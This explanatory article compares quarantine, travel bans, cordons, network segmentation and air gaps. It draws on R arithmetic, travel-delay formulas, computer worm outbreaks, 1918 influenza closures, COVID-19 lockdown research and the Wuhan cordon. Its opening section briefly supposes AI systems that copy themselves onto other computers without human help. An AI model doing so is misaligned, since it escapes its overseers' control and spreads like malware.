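# Cutting connectivity to contain what spreads: quarantine, travel restrictions, network segmentation and air gaps

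## What does cutting connections do to something that spreads?

Quarantine, travel restrictions, network segmentation and air gaps all work by removing connections through which something that copies itself could spread. Governments have used such measures against infectious disease for centuries. *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A* (Tognotti, 2013) defines the practice broadly as restraining the movement of people or goods because of a contagious disease. Network engineers later applied the idea to computer worms, which are malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. AI systems that could install working copies of themselves on other computers without human help would pose the same problem.

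Cutting connections can reduce transmission among people or machines that an infection has already reached, which can end the outbreak. It can also reduce the arrivals that start outbreaks elsewhere, but this usually only postpones them.

### Fewer contacts inside a population

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R: the average number of new infections that each infected person (or machine) causes. With R above 1, each round of infections is larger than the last. With R below 1, each round is smaller and the outbreak dies out. As Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, explain, estimates of R usually rest on three quantities:

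R = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days infectious

Suppose an infected person meets 10 people a day, has a 6% chance of infecting each of them, and stays infectious for 5 days. Then R = 10 × 0.06 × 5 = 3. Now remove a share c of the contacts and leave the other two quantities alone. R falls to R(1 − c), and the outbreak shrinks only if that product is below 1, which requires

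c > 1 − 1/R

For R = 3, the threshold is a cut of two thirds. A 70% cut lowers R to 0.9, so 1,000 infections fall to about 350 after ten rounds. A 60% cut lowers R only to 1.2, and the same 1,000 grow to about 6,200. That is still far slower growth than with no cut, when the 1,000 would become 59 million if there were enough people left to infect.

In the first days of the British lockdown of March 2020, Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues asked 1,356 adults whom they had met the day before (*Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*, 2020). The average was 2.8 people, 74% fewer than the 10.8 in a survey from before the pandemic. With R at 2.6 beforehand, a fall of about 62% would have been enough to bring it below 1, and Jarvis and colleagues estimated that it had dropped to 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.89). They inferred this from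 the drop in contacts, not from infection counts, so the estimate depends on people's memory of their contacts and on the assumption that each remaining contact was as risky as before. *Quantifying the impact of COVID-19 control measures using a Bayesian model*, which fits a model to case counts in British Columbia, estimates that people who were distancing had about 22% of their normal contacts, also well under the threshold for epidemic growth, which was 55% there.

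Cutting some kinds of contact reduces spread more than cutting others. According to *Mapping social distancing measures to the reproduction number for COVID-19*, R in the UK would have been about 2.0 if people had given up leisure contacts but kept those at work, at school and at home, and 1.5 if they had given up work contacts but kept leisure and household ones. Both are above 1, so the epidemic would still have grown. With only household contacts left, R would have been 0.45, but no real lockdown gets it that low, because some people still have to go out to work.

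R also varies with place and period. Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3, a range they attribute to local behaviour and surroundings. R does not measure speed. An R of 3 may mean that one case leads to three new cases by tomorrow or over two months. Speed is measured by the doubling time, which is how long the number infected takes to double during early growth.

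### Fewer arrivals from outside

A border closure leaves R inside the border where it was and changes only the number of infected people who arrive. To see what that is worth, let infections abroad double every T days, so that infected arrivals grow at the same pace: A × 2^(t/T) of them on day t, where A is the number on day 0. Now put up a barrier with leakage ε, meaning that a share ε of the traffic still crosses. Arrivals fall to

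ε × A × 2^(t/T) = A × 2^((t − D)/T), where D = T × log₂(1/ε)

The right-hand side is the original curve moved D days later. However many infected arrivals it takes to start an outbreak, the country reaches that number D days later.

Each halving of arrivals delays an outbreak by one doubling time. If infections double every 5 days, stopping half of all arrivals delays it by 5 days, stopping 90% by about 17, and stopping 99% by about 33. Going from 90% to 99% means stopping nine of every ten travellers who would still have got through, and it adds another 17 days.

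Clemens and Ginn (2020), in *Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics*, derive the same rule in terms of the growth rate. For an influenza with an R of 1.5, they calculate that cutting travel by 50%, 90% and 99% delays spread by 3.9, 12.8 and 25.6 days. *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza* models the time before the disease takes hold in a new country. The median wait is 57 days when 400 people a day travel from the source, 66 days with 100 and 83 days with 10, so each halving of travel adds roughly 5 days. The speed of the epidemic matters far more than the number of passengers. With 400 travellers a day and an R of 3.5, the wait is only 17 days.

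The 2009 influenza pandemic was a practical test of the rule. Air traffic to and from Mexico, where the outbreak began, fell by about 40%. In *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the spread with a model of world travel and found that this fall delayed the first imported case in other countries by less than 3 days on average. A 90% cut would have delayed it by about two weeks. For COVID-19 the delay could be longer, because growth was slower where health workers were already tracing contacts. *Effectiveness of interventions targeting air travellers for delaying local outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2* assumes a doubling time of 7.4 days under such conditions, with a range from 4.2 to 14. With these doubling times, the formula gives a delay of about 25 days for a 90% cut, with a range from 14 to 47.

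The formula assumes that infections grow exponentially at a steady rate at the source, that the barrier is in place by the time the first infected travellers leave, and that people behind it don't change their behaviour. Growth is seldom that steady. If the source country lowers its R, infections there double more slowly and the same barrier causes a longer delay. The assumption of steady growth is even less reliable for malware. Muchnik, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2020) found in *Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach* that most malware outbreaks that grew rapidly at first died out before they reached a significant fraction of machines.

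A late barrier does much less than the formula suggests. In *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures*, Borgs, Huang and Zhao (2025) studied two large communities with regular travel between them. They proved that a ban imposed once the outbreak is noticeable in one community does not change the chance of a large outbreak in the other or its final size, and barely changes its timing. By then, travellers have brought in enough infections for the outbreak to grow without further travel. Bringing R below 1 in the second community at that same point does work, even with travel open, because the infected remain a vanishingly small share of its population. The proof applies to very large populations, and Borgs and colleagues accept that a strict ban can work in small communities if the outbreak is caught early.

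Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, simulated travel bans that began at different times. With an R of 1.5 in both the source and receiving communities and no restrictions, the disease infected 49.4% of the receiving community. A complete travel ban within the first few days of spread abroad cut that by more than 98%. A ban triggered by the first case detected at home began on about day 73 and cut it by 73%, but waiting for 11 home cases reduced the benefit to under 20%. These figures are averages over thousands of runs, and much of the benefit comes from chance, which the delay formula leaves out. A few infected arrivals may infect nobody, so a ban that keeps their number very low sometimes prevents the outbreak altogether. Where R in the receiving community is already below 1, arrivals who do infect others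 start only short chains of infection.

If an outbreak takes hold and nobody changes their behaviour, its final size does not depend on when it starts. In the standard model, R alone determines the share of people eventually infected, which is about 94% for R = 3. Clemens and Ginn looked for this pattern in the influenza pandemics of 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009. Countries with half as much international travel before the pandemic met the disease one to two weeks later, with no detectable reduction in deaths. They compared ordinary travel levels, so the result does not show how useful an emergency closure would be. Delay helps when people use it, for instance to vaccinate, prepare hospitals or lower R. Bajardi and colleagues judged that two weeks would have been enough time to improve surveillance and allocate resources in 2009, but far too little to make and distribute a vaccine.

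Travel cuts can help end an epidemic when each infected region seeds, on average, fewer than one other region. *Eliminating COVID-19* (2020) shows that this regional reproduction number falls in proportion to travel, so a travel cut combined with local distancing can decide whether the disease disappears. Bajardi and colleagues calculated a similar number for the world's airports and found that it stays well above 1 unless the cut is extreme or the disease barely spreads, because a few hubs have so many connections.

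### What each form of disconnection cuts

Isolation and quarantine are distinct in both law and medicine. Under the International Health Regulations, whose amended text accompanies WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), isolation separates people who are ill or contaminated, while quarantine restricts or separates people who are not ill but may have been exposed. Authorities use quarantine because some infections spread before symptoms appear, but it is harder to justify than isolation. According to *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health*, this is because quarantine confines people who may never have caught the disease and often keeps them close to others who have, which raises their risk.

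The main forms of disconnection differ in what they cut and in who pays for it.

| Form | What it cuts | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Contacts of people or machines known to be infected | The infected |
| Quarantine | Contacts of those who may have been exposed | The exposed, many of them uninfected |
| Cordon | Movement across a guarded line around an area | Everyone inside, infected or not, and their trading partners |
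| Border closure | Arrivals from other countries or regions | Travellers, divided families, trade and tourism |
| Port blocking | All traffic to one numbered network service, such as TCP 445 for Windows file sharing | Everyone with a legitimate use for that service |
| Network segmentation | Traffic between zones of a network, except what the filters allow | Staff who work across zones, and the administrators who maintain the filters |
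| Air gap | Every network connection between a system and the outside | Operators, who have to carry data and updates in by hand |

Isolation and quarantine lower R, and so does segmentation, because each infected machine can reach fewer others. Border closures and air gaps reduce arrivals but do nothing about an infection that is already inside. A cordon also protects the people outside it by reducing arrivals from the enclosed area, but R inside it may stay as high as before. Blocking ports at the edge of a company's network keeps a worm out, while blocking them between machines inside the network slows a worm's spread.

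The broader the cut, the more harmless traffic it stops. When the Code-Red worm attacked web servers in 2001, some administrators blocked incoming connections to TCP port 80, which ordinary website visitors also use. According to *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, others kept their public sites open because their routers could recognise the worm's content.

### How far malware behaves like a disease

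The same equations describe the spread of diseases and computer worms, up to a point. Moore and colleagues modelled Code-Red with a classic epidemic model in which new infections depend on the number of infected machines, the share still vulnerable and the rate of contact. In this model, growth is exponential at first and levels off as the worm runs out of targets. Code-Red itself infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (2019) distinguishes malware that passes from victim to victim from malware that reaches all its victims from one central source, as cholera can from a contaminated well. Cutting contacts between victims does nothing to stop the second kind, so the defender has to close the source.

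The first difference between computer infections and diseases is the role of distance. *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases* points out that an infected computer stays where it is and attacks other machines across the internet, often at a pace limited only by bandwidth. Spread can therefore be too fast for any human response. If a disease doubles every 5 days, stopping 99% of traffic delays its spread by 33 days. The Slammer worm of 2003 doubled in under ten seconds, so the same cut would have delayed it by about a minute.

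Diseases and worms also differ in recovery. Most acute infections end within weeks, which limits the "days infectious" in the formula for R, but a machine can keep spreading a worm until somebody intervenes. So Moore and colleagues' model has no recovery, and in such a model a partial cut in contacts slows the worm but never stops it. They describe a proposal to limit how quickly every machine can contact new addresses. This could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but its growth would still be exponential. An equivalent 90% cut in contacts would end any disease with an R below 10.

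Unlike doctors, people defending computers can disconnect an infected machine or switch it off at once, wipe it and restore it from a clean copy. Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed in 2010 that internet providers routinely cut off infected computers, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. Schneier on Security's *Internet Quarantines* (2010) discusses the plan as quarantine, though in medical terms it is closer to isolation. In practice, repair is much slower than it could be. Moore and colleagues report that it took sixteen days for the underlying flaw to be fixed on most machines hit by Code-Red, and that thousands still had it six weeks later.

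Computers also resemble one another more than people do, so a single flaw in a popular program can expose millions of machines. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* argues that the standard picture of epidemics fails for computer viruses because they spread through networks with a few extremely well-connected members. Cutting a given share of links at random can leave these hubs with enough connections to sustain an outbreak, so the threshold of 1 − 1/R, which is calculated as if every machine were average, can be too low.

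Malware also has an author, who can study the defence. LaBrea, a tool from the Code-Red period, slowed worms by answering their probes and then holding each connection open, which kept the worm waiting. Moore and colleagues noted that a worm's author could easily get round this by writing a worm that did not wait for replies.

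## Did lockdowns and closures save lives in 1918 and in COVID-19?

Closures slowed influenza in 1918 and COVID-19 in 2020. How many lives they saved depends on what happened to the infections they postponed. In 1918 there was no effective vaccine, and most cities reopened within weeks. Cities that acted early had a much lower peak in deaths than cities that acted later, but their total deaths over the autumn and winter were only about a fifth lower, and some of that difference may have other causes. Vaccines against COVID-19 arrived within a year, so infections postponed that long were far less likely to kill. The main dispute about 2020 is how much of the slowdown government orders caused, because people were also avoiding one another by choice.

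### What American cities did in 1918

The deadliest wave of the 1918 influenza reached Boston in late August and then moved west. American cities responded with non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), which are measures other than drugs or vaccines. They closed schools, banned public gatherings, isolated the sick and quarantined people who had been near them. Each city chose its own mix of measures and when to use them, so researchers can compare the cities.

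Markel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, used newspapers and health records to reconstruct when 43 cities introduced their measures. Over 24 weeks these cities had 115,340 excess deaths from influenza and pneumonia (deaths above the usual number for the season), or 500 per 100,000 residents. For each city, they counted the days between when deaths began to accelerate and the first measure. In the 21 cities that responded fastest, the median death rate in the peak week was 68 per 100,000, 46% lower than the 126 in the slowest 21. The median total was 451 per 100,000 in the faster cities, 22% lower than the 580 in the slower ones.

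Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, found much the same in 17 cities. Peak death rates were about 50% lower in cities that introduced several measures early than in the others. Total deaths were about 20% lower, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. According to CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007), closing schools, churches and theatres appeared to help more than other measures.

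The best-known number from the 43 cities is much weaker evidence than it looks that acting early delayed the peak in deaths. Markel and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.74 between a city's response time and the time to its peak in deaths, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. But they count the time to the peak from the day the first measure began. Suppose deaths peaked exactly 21 days after they accelerated in every city, whatever officials did. A city that acted on day 1 would reach its peak 20 days later, and a city that acted on day 15 would reach it 6 days later. The correlation would be −1 even if the measures achieved nothing. If we count from the day deaths accelerated, using the dates that Markel and colleagues list, acting early did not postpone the peak, which came after a median of 20 days in the 21 cities that acted fastest and 22 to 23 days in the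 rest.

The other correlations do not have this flaw, but they are weak. Response time correlates at 0.31 with the height of the peak and at 0.37 with total deaths, so it accounts for only about 14% of the variation in how the cities rank by total deaths.

| City | Days from acceleration of deaths to first measure | Days of measures, each type counted separately | Peak weekly excess deaths per 100,000 | Total excess deaths per 100,000 |
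|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Rapids | 17 | 62 | 15 | 211 |
| Minneapolis | 6 | 116 | 38 | 267 |
| St Louis | 1 | 143 | 30 | 358 |
| St Paul | 35 | 28 | 56 | 413 |
| New York | 11 days before | 73 | 90 | 452 |
| San Francisco | 11 | 67 | 143 | 673 |
| Philadelphia | 8 | 51 | 250 | 748 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 | 53 | 131 | 807 |

Minneapolis and St Paul face each other across the Mississippi, and influenza reached them at about the same time. Minneapolis closed schools and banned gatherings in October 1918. Officials in St Paul doubted that closures would work and left most of the city open into November. St Paul's death rate was 55% higher than Minneapolis's. But Grand Rapids had the lowest death rate of the 43 cities studied, even though its response was late and brief. Pittsburgh had the highest, even though it responded a day sooner than Philadelphia.

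Geography complicates comparisons between distant cities. Cities farther west had more warning, and Omaha's health commissioner justified closing public places by pointing to what had already happened in the East. But the virus may also have become milder as it travelled, which would make western measures look more effective than they were. Most western cities kept measures in force for a long time, yet Markel and colleagues give a total of 529 deaths per 100,000 for the West, close to the East's 555 and higher than the 413 for the Midwest and South.

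Researchers also disagree about what some cities did. New York kept its schools open and relied on isolation, quarantine and staggered business hours. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), the historian John Barry objected to how Markel and colleagues had recorded this, arguing that New York had announced a quarantine but probably never seriously enforced it. Markel's team defended its reading of the records in CDC's *A Commentary on the JAMA Study's Interpretation of the Influenza Experiences*. If Barry is right, New York is not evidence that isolation and quarantine worked without closures.

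### Why many cities had a second wave

Many cities in the Midwest, South and West had two peaks in deaths. Markel and colleagues found no city where the second peak came while the first set of measures was in force. Deaths typically fell after a city closed and rose again after it reopened. This pattern is better evidence that closures worked than the comparison between cities, because each city's climate, housing and population changed little over that time. It is not conclusive, since cities usually imposed measures as cases rose and lifted them once cases had fallen.

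Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, built a model to explain the double peaks and fitted it to weekly deaths in 16 cities for which the start and end dates of the measures had survived. In the model, measures reduce transmission while they are in force, and people can also cut their own contacts when deaths are high. It reproduced the observed pattern well. San Francisco, St Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City did best, cutting transmission by as much as 30 to 50%. But total deaths fell by only perhaps 10 to 30%, and in many cities the effect was very small because officials had acted too late and reopened too early.

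A simple calculation shows how a large cut in transmission can lead to such a small cut in deaths. If an influenza has an R of 2, each infected person at first infects two others, and the epidemic stops growing once half the population is immune. Many people are still infectious at that point, so in the standard model the epidemic goes on to infect about 80% of the population.

Now suppose a city cuts transmission by 40%, which lowers R to 1.2, and keeps its measures until the first wave ends, with 31% of people infected. The other 69% are still susceptible, so when the city reopens, each remaining case infects 2 × 0.69, or about 1.4 people. A second wave follows and brings the total infected to 65%. That is about a fifth fewer people than if the city had done nothing, even though its first wave was less than half the size.

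So without a vaccine, temporary measures can prevent only the infections beyond the point where immunity stops the epidemic from growing. In this example they could at best reduce the total from 80% to just over 50%. Stricter measures do not necessarily prevent more infections. If a city stops nearly all transmission for a month and then reopens completely, almost everyone is still susceptible, so the epidemic starts again from close to the beginning.

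In Scientific American's *Quick Action Slowed Spread of 1918 Flu*, Ferguson said, "Largely they were just delaying the inevitable," but added that the measures could still prevent the extra deaths of an uncontrolled epidemic. A city can fare worse than others and still have benefited from closing. San Francisco had two peaks and the third-highest death total among the cities in the table, though it was one of the four that reduced transmission most. Medical Xpress' *Rapid response was crucial to containing the 1918 flu pandemic* (2007) reports an estimate that San Francisco's deaths would have been 25% higher without the measures.

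### Do the results survive better tests?

Cities with many deaths had more reason to impose measures and keep them, which links heavy restrictions to high mortality and hides some of their benefit. Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, tried to correct for this by using distance from Boston as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects a city's deaths only through how much the city intervened. Cities farther away had longer to prepare, and they did intervene more, with a correlation of 0.65 between distance and days of measures.

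Barro first predicted each city's days of measures from its distance from Boston and whether it had a powerful mayor. He then tested whether the predicted days, rather than the actual days, were associated with lower death rates in 45 cities. A city's deaths could not change its distance from Boston, so this removes the bias that arises when cities impose measures in response to their own deaths.

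More days of measures clearly flattened the curve. The worst week averaged 4.6 times as many deaths as a typical week, and about 47 more days of measures, counting each type separately, lowered that ratio by 1.1. The same increase lowered total deaths by an estimated 8%, but that estimate was not statistically different from zero.

Barro's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% fewer deaths to 6% more, so his estimate is compatible with the reduction of a fifth that Hatchett and colleagues found. Barro warns that distance from Boston predicts the measures less reliably in this part of the analysis. Distance is also open to question as an instrument, because it may have affected deaths other than through the measures. People in the West may have used the extra warning to take their own precautions, or the virus may have weakened on the way. Barro did rule out one such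 route, that western cities had gained more immunity from the milder spring wave.

Comparing cities within the same state avoids most of the trouble with geography. In *Public Health Interventions and Mortality during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, Buckles, Coleman and Price used computers to read millions of handwritten death certificates, which let them study smaller places. Of the 39 cities in Ohio and Massachusetts with at least 25,000 people, four took no measures that autumn. For each, they built a "synthetic control", an average of other cities in the same state, weighted to match the city's population and its monthly death rates from January to August 1918. The difference in death rates between the city and its synthetic control that autumn is the estimated effect of doing nothing.

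Peak death rates were higher than in the synthetic control in all four cities, by 126% in Waltham, 107% in Fitchburg, 97% in Pittsfield and 19% in Hamilton. According to the paper's summary, the peak was "more than twice as high" in cities without measures, but this is strictly true only of Waltham and Fitchburg. In Waltham and Pittsfield, daily death rates stayed at or above those of the comparison cities for 90 days, so the closures elsewhere seem to have prevented deaths. In the comparison cities for Fitchburg and Hamilton, some of the deaths avoided at first happened later. The sample is only four cities, and their officials' reasons for doing nothing might be connected with other things that raised mortality.

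These results agree more closely than their summaries do. Closures lowered the peak in nearly every analysis, but their effect on total deaths was smaller and harder to detect, as one would expect from such short measures. According to Barro, the average city closed schools for 36 days, banned gatherings for 36 days, and used isolation or quarantine for 18. He suggests that the effect on total deaths may have been weak because the measures ended too soon or because they only delayed deaths. These explanations are hard to tell apart in an epidemic without a vaccine, because a closure that ends while most people are still susceptible mainly delays deaths. As evidence for longer measures, he cites Australia, where a strict maritime quarantine kept influenza out until 1919 and the eventual death rate was low.

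Hansen, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *School Closures, Mortality, and Human Capital*, examined about 2,100 Swedish school districts and confirmed that schools closed in response to local surges in deaths. Where they closed faster, peak mortality among children of primary-school age was lower. Chapelle (2020), in *The medium-term impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, followed 43 American cities beyond the pandemic and found more deaths in later years where measures had lasted long. He suggests this was because fewer people there had become immune. If so, the measures delayed some deaths past the 24 weeks that the other American studies cover, and the true reduction in deaths was smaller than a fifth.

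None of these studies can show why transmission fell. When San Francisco's officials met in October 1918 to discuss closing places of amusement, theatre owners reported that fear was already keeping audiences away. One theatre had lost 40% of its revenue. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP News that the lack of records of what people did weakens the case for the measures. Hatchett replied that the outcome matters more than whether orders or private caution produced it. His answer is fair for a health department choosing whether to act, but less helpful to a government deciding between an order and a recommendation, which was the choice in 2020.

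### How researchers estimated the effect of COVID-19 lockdowns

Restrictions went much further in 2020 than in 1918, when cities staggered business hours but seldom closed ordinary shops. Researchers in 2020 also had daily counts of cases and deaths from many countries, which three early studies used in different ways.

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, used deaths in 11 countries to infer how many people had caught the virus each day. They used deaths because testing missed most infections that spring and deaths were easier to count. The calculation relied on the share of infected people who die and the usual time between infection and death. They then estimated how far R had fallen when each measure began. By their estimate, lockdowns reduced transmission by 81%, while the other measures had little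 detectable effect. They also estimated that all the measures together had averted about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020.

Both results depend on the model's assumption that R can change only on days when a government introduces a measure. If people began to stay at home because of the news from Italy, the model attributes the effect to whichever measure came nearest in time. The 3.1 million figure also comes from a comparison with a scenario in which nobody changes their behaviour while hospitals overflow, which no country would have experienced.

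In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020), Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues reran the original code and concluded that it could not reliably separate the effects of individual measures, because most governments had introduced several within days of each other. Transmission fell in Sweden without a lockdown, so to fit the Swedish data, the model had to give a ban on public events a large effect that the ban did not have in other countries. The researchers did not doubt that the measures as a whole had slowed the virus.

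Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) had more variation to work with. In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* they used cases as well as deaths from 41 countries, which had introduced measures in different orders and combinations. These are their central estimates, with 95% intervals:

| Measure | Reduction in R |
|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people | 42% (17 to 60%) |
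| Closing schools and universities | 38% (16 to 54%) |
| Closing most non-essential businesses | 27% (−3 to 49%) |
| Adding a stay-at-home order to the other measures | 13% (−5 to 31%) |

The effects multiply, so the limit on gatherings and the closures of schools and businesses together leave 0.58 × 0.62 × 0.73, or 26%, of the original transmission. That lowers an R of 3 to about 0.8, so on the central estimates the epidemic would have shrunk without a stay-at-home order. This is uncertain because the intervals are wide. School closures were also often among the first signs to the public that the danger was serious, so their estimated effect may include people's own caution. Much of the same team later found that closing schools had a far smaller effect in Europe's second wave, when schools had introduced precautions and people already knew about the pandemic.

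Hsiang, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of large-scale anti-contagion policies on the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated the effects of policies without using an epidemic model. They collected about 1,700 local, regional and national policies from China, South Korea, Italy, Iran, France and the United States, and measured how the daily growth of infections changed in each place as policies came into force. Without policies, infections grew by about 38% a day. They estimated that the measures had prevented or delayed about 61 million confirmed cases by early April 2020, corresponding to about 495 million infections.

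The estimates of growth rates are more trustworthy than the total number of averted cases. Infections that double every two days grow more than a hundredfold in two weeks, so a modest error in the growth rate, or a little voluntary caution, greatly changes the total. The total also includes infections that were "prevented or delayed", and, as in 1918, a delay saves a life only if the person then never catches the disease or catches it when it is less dangerous. Vaccination, which began in December 2020, gave delay a benefit it did not have in 1918.

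### Orders and voluntary behaviour

People began to avoid one another before governments told them to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile-phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses. They compared neighbouring areas that shared a local economy but had different rules, so that fear of the virus would be similar on both sides of the boundary. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that.

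This is good evidence that studies of lockdowns can attribute to orders changes that people made voluntarily. It does not show that orders accounted for a tenth of the reduction in the virus's spread. Visits to shops are only one kind of contact, and the study compares local orders, so it misses any effect a governor's announcement had on behaviour on both sides of a boundary. The British survey of contacts in the first days of lockdown cannot separate the effect of orders from voluntary changes either, because it counted meetings but did not record why people avoided them.

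The timing of Britain's first lockdown raises a similar doubt. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, estimated that fatal infections were probably already declining when the lockdown began on 23 March 2020. His argument depends on how precisely infections can be dated from deaths several weeks later. But the government had already asked people on 16 March to avoid non-essential contact, and had closed schools and pubs by the end of that week. So even if Wood is right, his result is evidence against the view that only a stay-at-home order could have reversed the epidemic, but not against the earlier measures.

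In *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19 Mortality* (2022), Herby, Jonung and Hanke combined the results of earlier studies and reached a much more sweeping conclusion. They estimated that lockdowns in Europe and the United States in the spring of 2020 had reduced COVID-19 deaths by 0.2% on average, and later revised the figure to 3.2%.

Their figure and Flaxman and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted measure different effects. Herby and colleagues compared mandatory restrictions with recommendations alone, under which people would still have distanced themselves. Flaxman and colleagues compared all the changes of that spring with no change. If much of the distancing was voluntary, the orders could have had a small effect even though distancing had a very large one.

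Even for the narrower question, 0.2% is not a reliable answer. It is an average weighted by statistical precision, and a single study carried most of the weight. Herby and colleagues counted any mandatory measure as a lockdown, so a mask rule counts as one just as a stay-at-home order does. They excluded epidemic models, arguing that such models assume restrictions work, which is a reasonable worry about the model of Flaxman and colleagues. But Herby and colleagues also excluded studies of whether locking down earlier saved more lives than locking down later, and timing matters greatly when infections double every few days. Many of the studies they kept compare the strictness of rules with deaths across countries or states. Governments tighten rules when deaths rise, which makes strict rules look ineffective in such comparisons, the same problem Barro tried to solve for 1918.

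The Royal Society's 2023 review, *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its reviewers found that stay-at-home orders, physical distancing and limits on gatherings were repeatedly associated with substantial reductions in transmission, and that stricter measures tended to have larger effects. However, they looked mainly at transmission, while Herby and colleagues looked at deaths. Almost all the studies were observational, and governments usually imposed several measures at once, so the review strongly supports packages of restrictions but gives much less support to any particular order. It also did not weigh the benefits against the economic costs and social harms.

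### Would an earlier lockdown have saved more lives?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has legal powers to demand evidence, published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. It found that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the actual one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000 deaths up to 1 July 2020. The inquiry also concluded that the government might have avoided a full lockdown if it had introduced distancing and isolation sooner.

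The direction of this finding is easy to accept, because when an epidemic is doubling every few days, a week's delay means that any later decline starts from a much higher level. The precise number comes from a model that assumes people would have responded to an order on 16 March much as they did on 23 March, when the news was worse. If many people were already cutting their contacts during that week, the earlier order would have had less effect.

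The number also covers only the first wave. People who escaped infection that spring could still catch the virus in the autumn or winter, as people in St Louis and San Francisco had found in 1918. Some of the 23,000 might have died then, before a vaccine reached them. Others would have lived long enough to receive one. Treatment had also improved. By the summer of 2020, a British trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen.

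## Can a cordon hold an outbreak at its source?

A cordon rarely holds an outbreak at its source, because officials usually draw it after infected people have left. Closing Wuhan in January 2020 delayed COVID-19 in other Chinese cities by about three days. It had a larger effect abroad, keeping many infected travellers from reaching other countries until outbreaks elsewhere in China had grown. Cordons against Ebola in West Africa in 2014 also came late, and some made people hide from health workers looking for the sick. *The effect of travel restrictions on the geographical spread of COVID-19* reports that cordons have historically, at best, delayed outbreaks elsewhere.

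### Who had left Wuhan before it closed

At 10 a.m. on 23 January 2020, the Chinese authorities stopped all transport in and out of Wuhan, a city of 11 million people and the main transport hub of central China. According to *Changing travel patterns in China*, the order suspended services at airports, train stations, long-distance bus stations and commercial ports. The authorities extended the restrictions to the rest of Hubei province within days. By the number of people inside, this was probably the largest cordon ever attempted.

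The closure of Wuhan came two days before Lunar New Year, when millions of people travel to see their families. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, report that 4.3 million people left the city between 11 January and the closure. In 2017 and 2018, an average of 5.2 million left in the 15 days before the holiday, so most of the usual travellers had already gone. The cordon did stop travel after the holiday. Hardly anyone left in the 25 days after New Year, when about 6.7 million people normally do.

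Travel in and out of Wuhan fell by 98% once the cordon was in place, leaving a leakage of 2%, according to *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, which used location data from the Chinese internet company Baidu. Infections were doubling about every 4.2 days, so the delay formula gives 4.2 × log₂(1/0.02), or about 24 days.

That would have been the delay if nobody infected had left before 23 January. *Impact of international travel and border control measures on the global spread* estimates that the first infected traveller left mainland China around 31 December, more than three weeks earlier. By 13 January, the chance of at least one infected traveller leaving on any given day was above 95%. Within China, 59 cities reported their first case on the day Wuhan closed, more than on any other day.

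### How long the delay was

Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) estimated the cordon's effect with a global simulation in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*. Their model has more than 3,200 local populations, most of them centred on an airport, linked by flight and ground-travel data. They adjusted it until it reproduced the infections that travellers had carried abroad before the closure, then ran it with and without the cordon. They left transmission within each place unchanged, so the difference between the two runs is the effect of the cordon alone, as far as the model is right.

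The cordon made no noticeable difference to the epidemic in Wuhan and delayed it by about three days in the rest of mainland China. In the model, there were about 118,000 infections in Wuhan and 7,500 elsewhere in the country just before the closure. The infections outside Wuhan were only 6% of the total, but they were enough to keep the epidemic growing without new arrivals.

Tian and colleagues found nearly the same delay without simulating the epidemic. They recorded when each city reported its first case and fitted a statistical model that allowed for the city's location, population and number of incoming travellers. Cities that the virus reached after the closure had their first case 2.91 days later than the earlier pattern predicted (95% confidence interval 2.54 to 3.29). This estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed on 23 January, such as people elsewhere cancelling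 their trips. But the method and the simulation have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes three days a fairly solid estimate.

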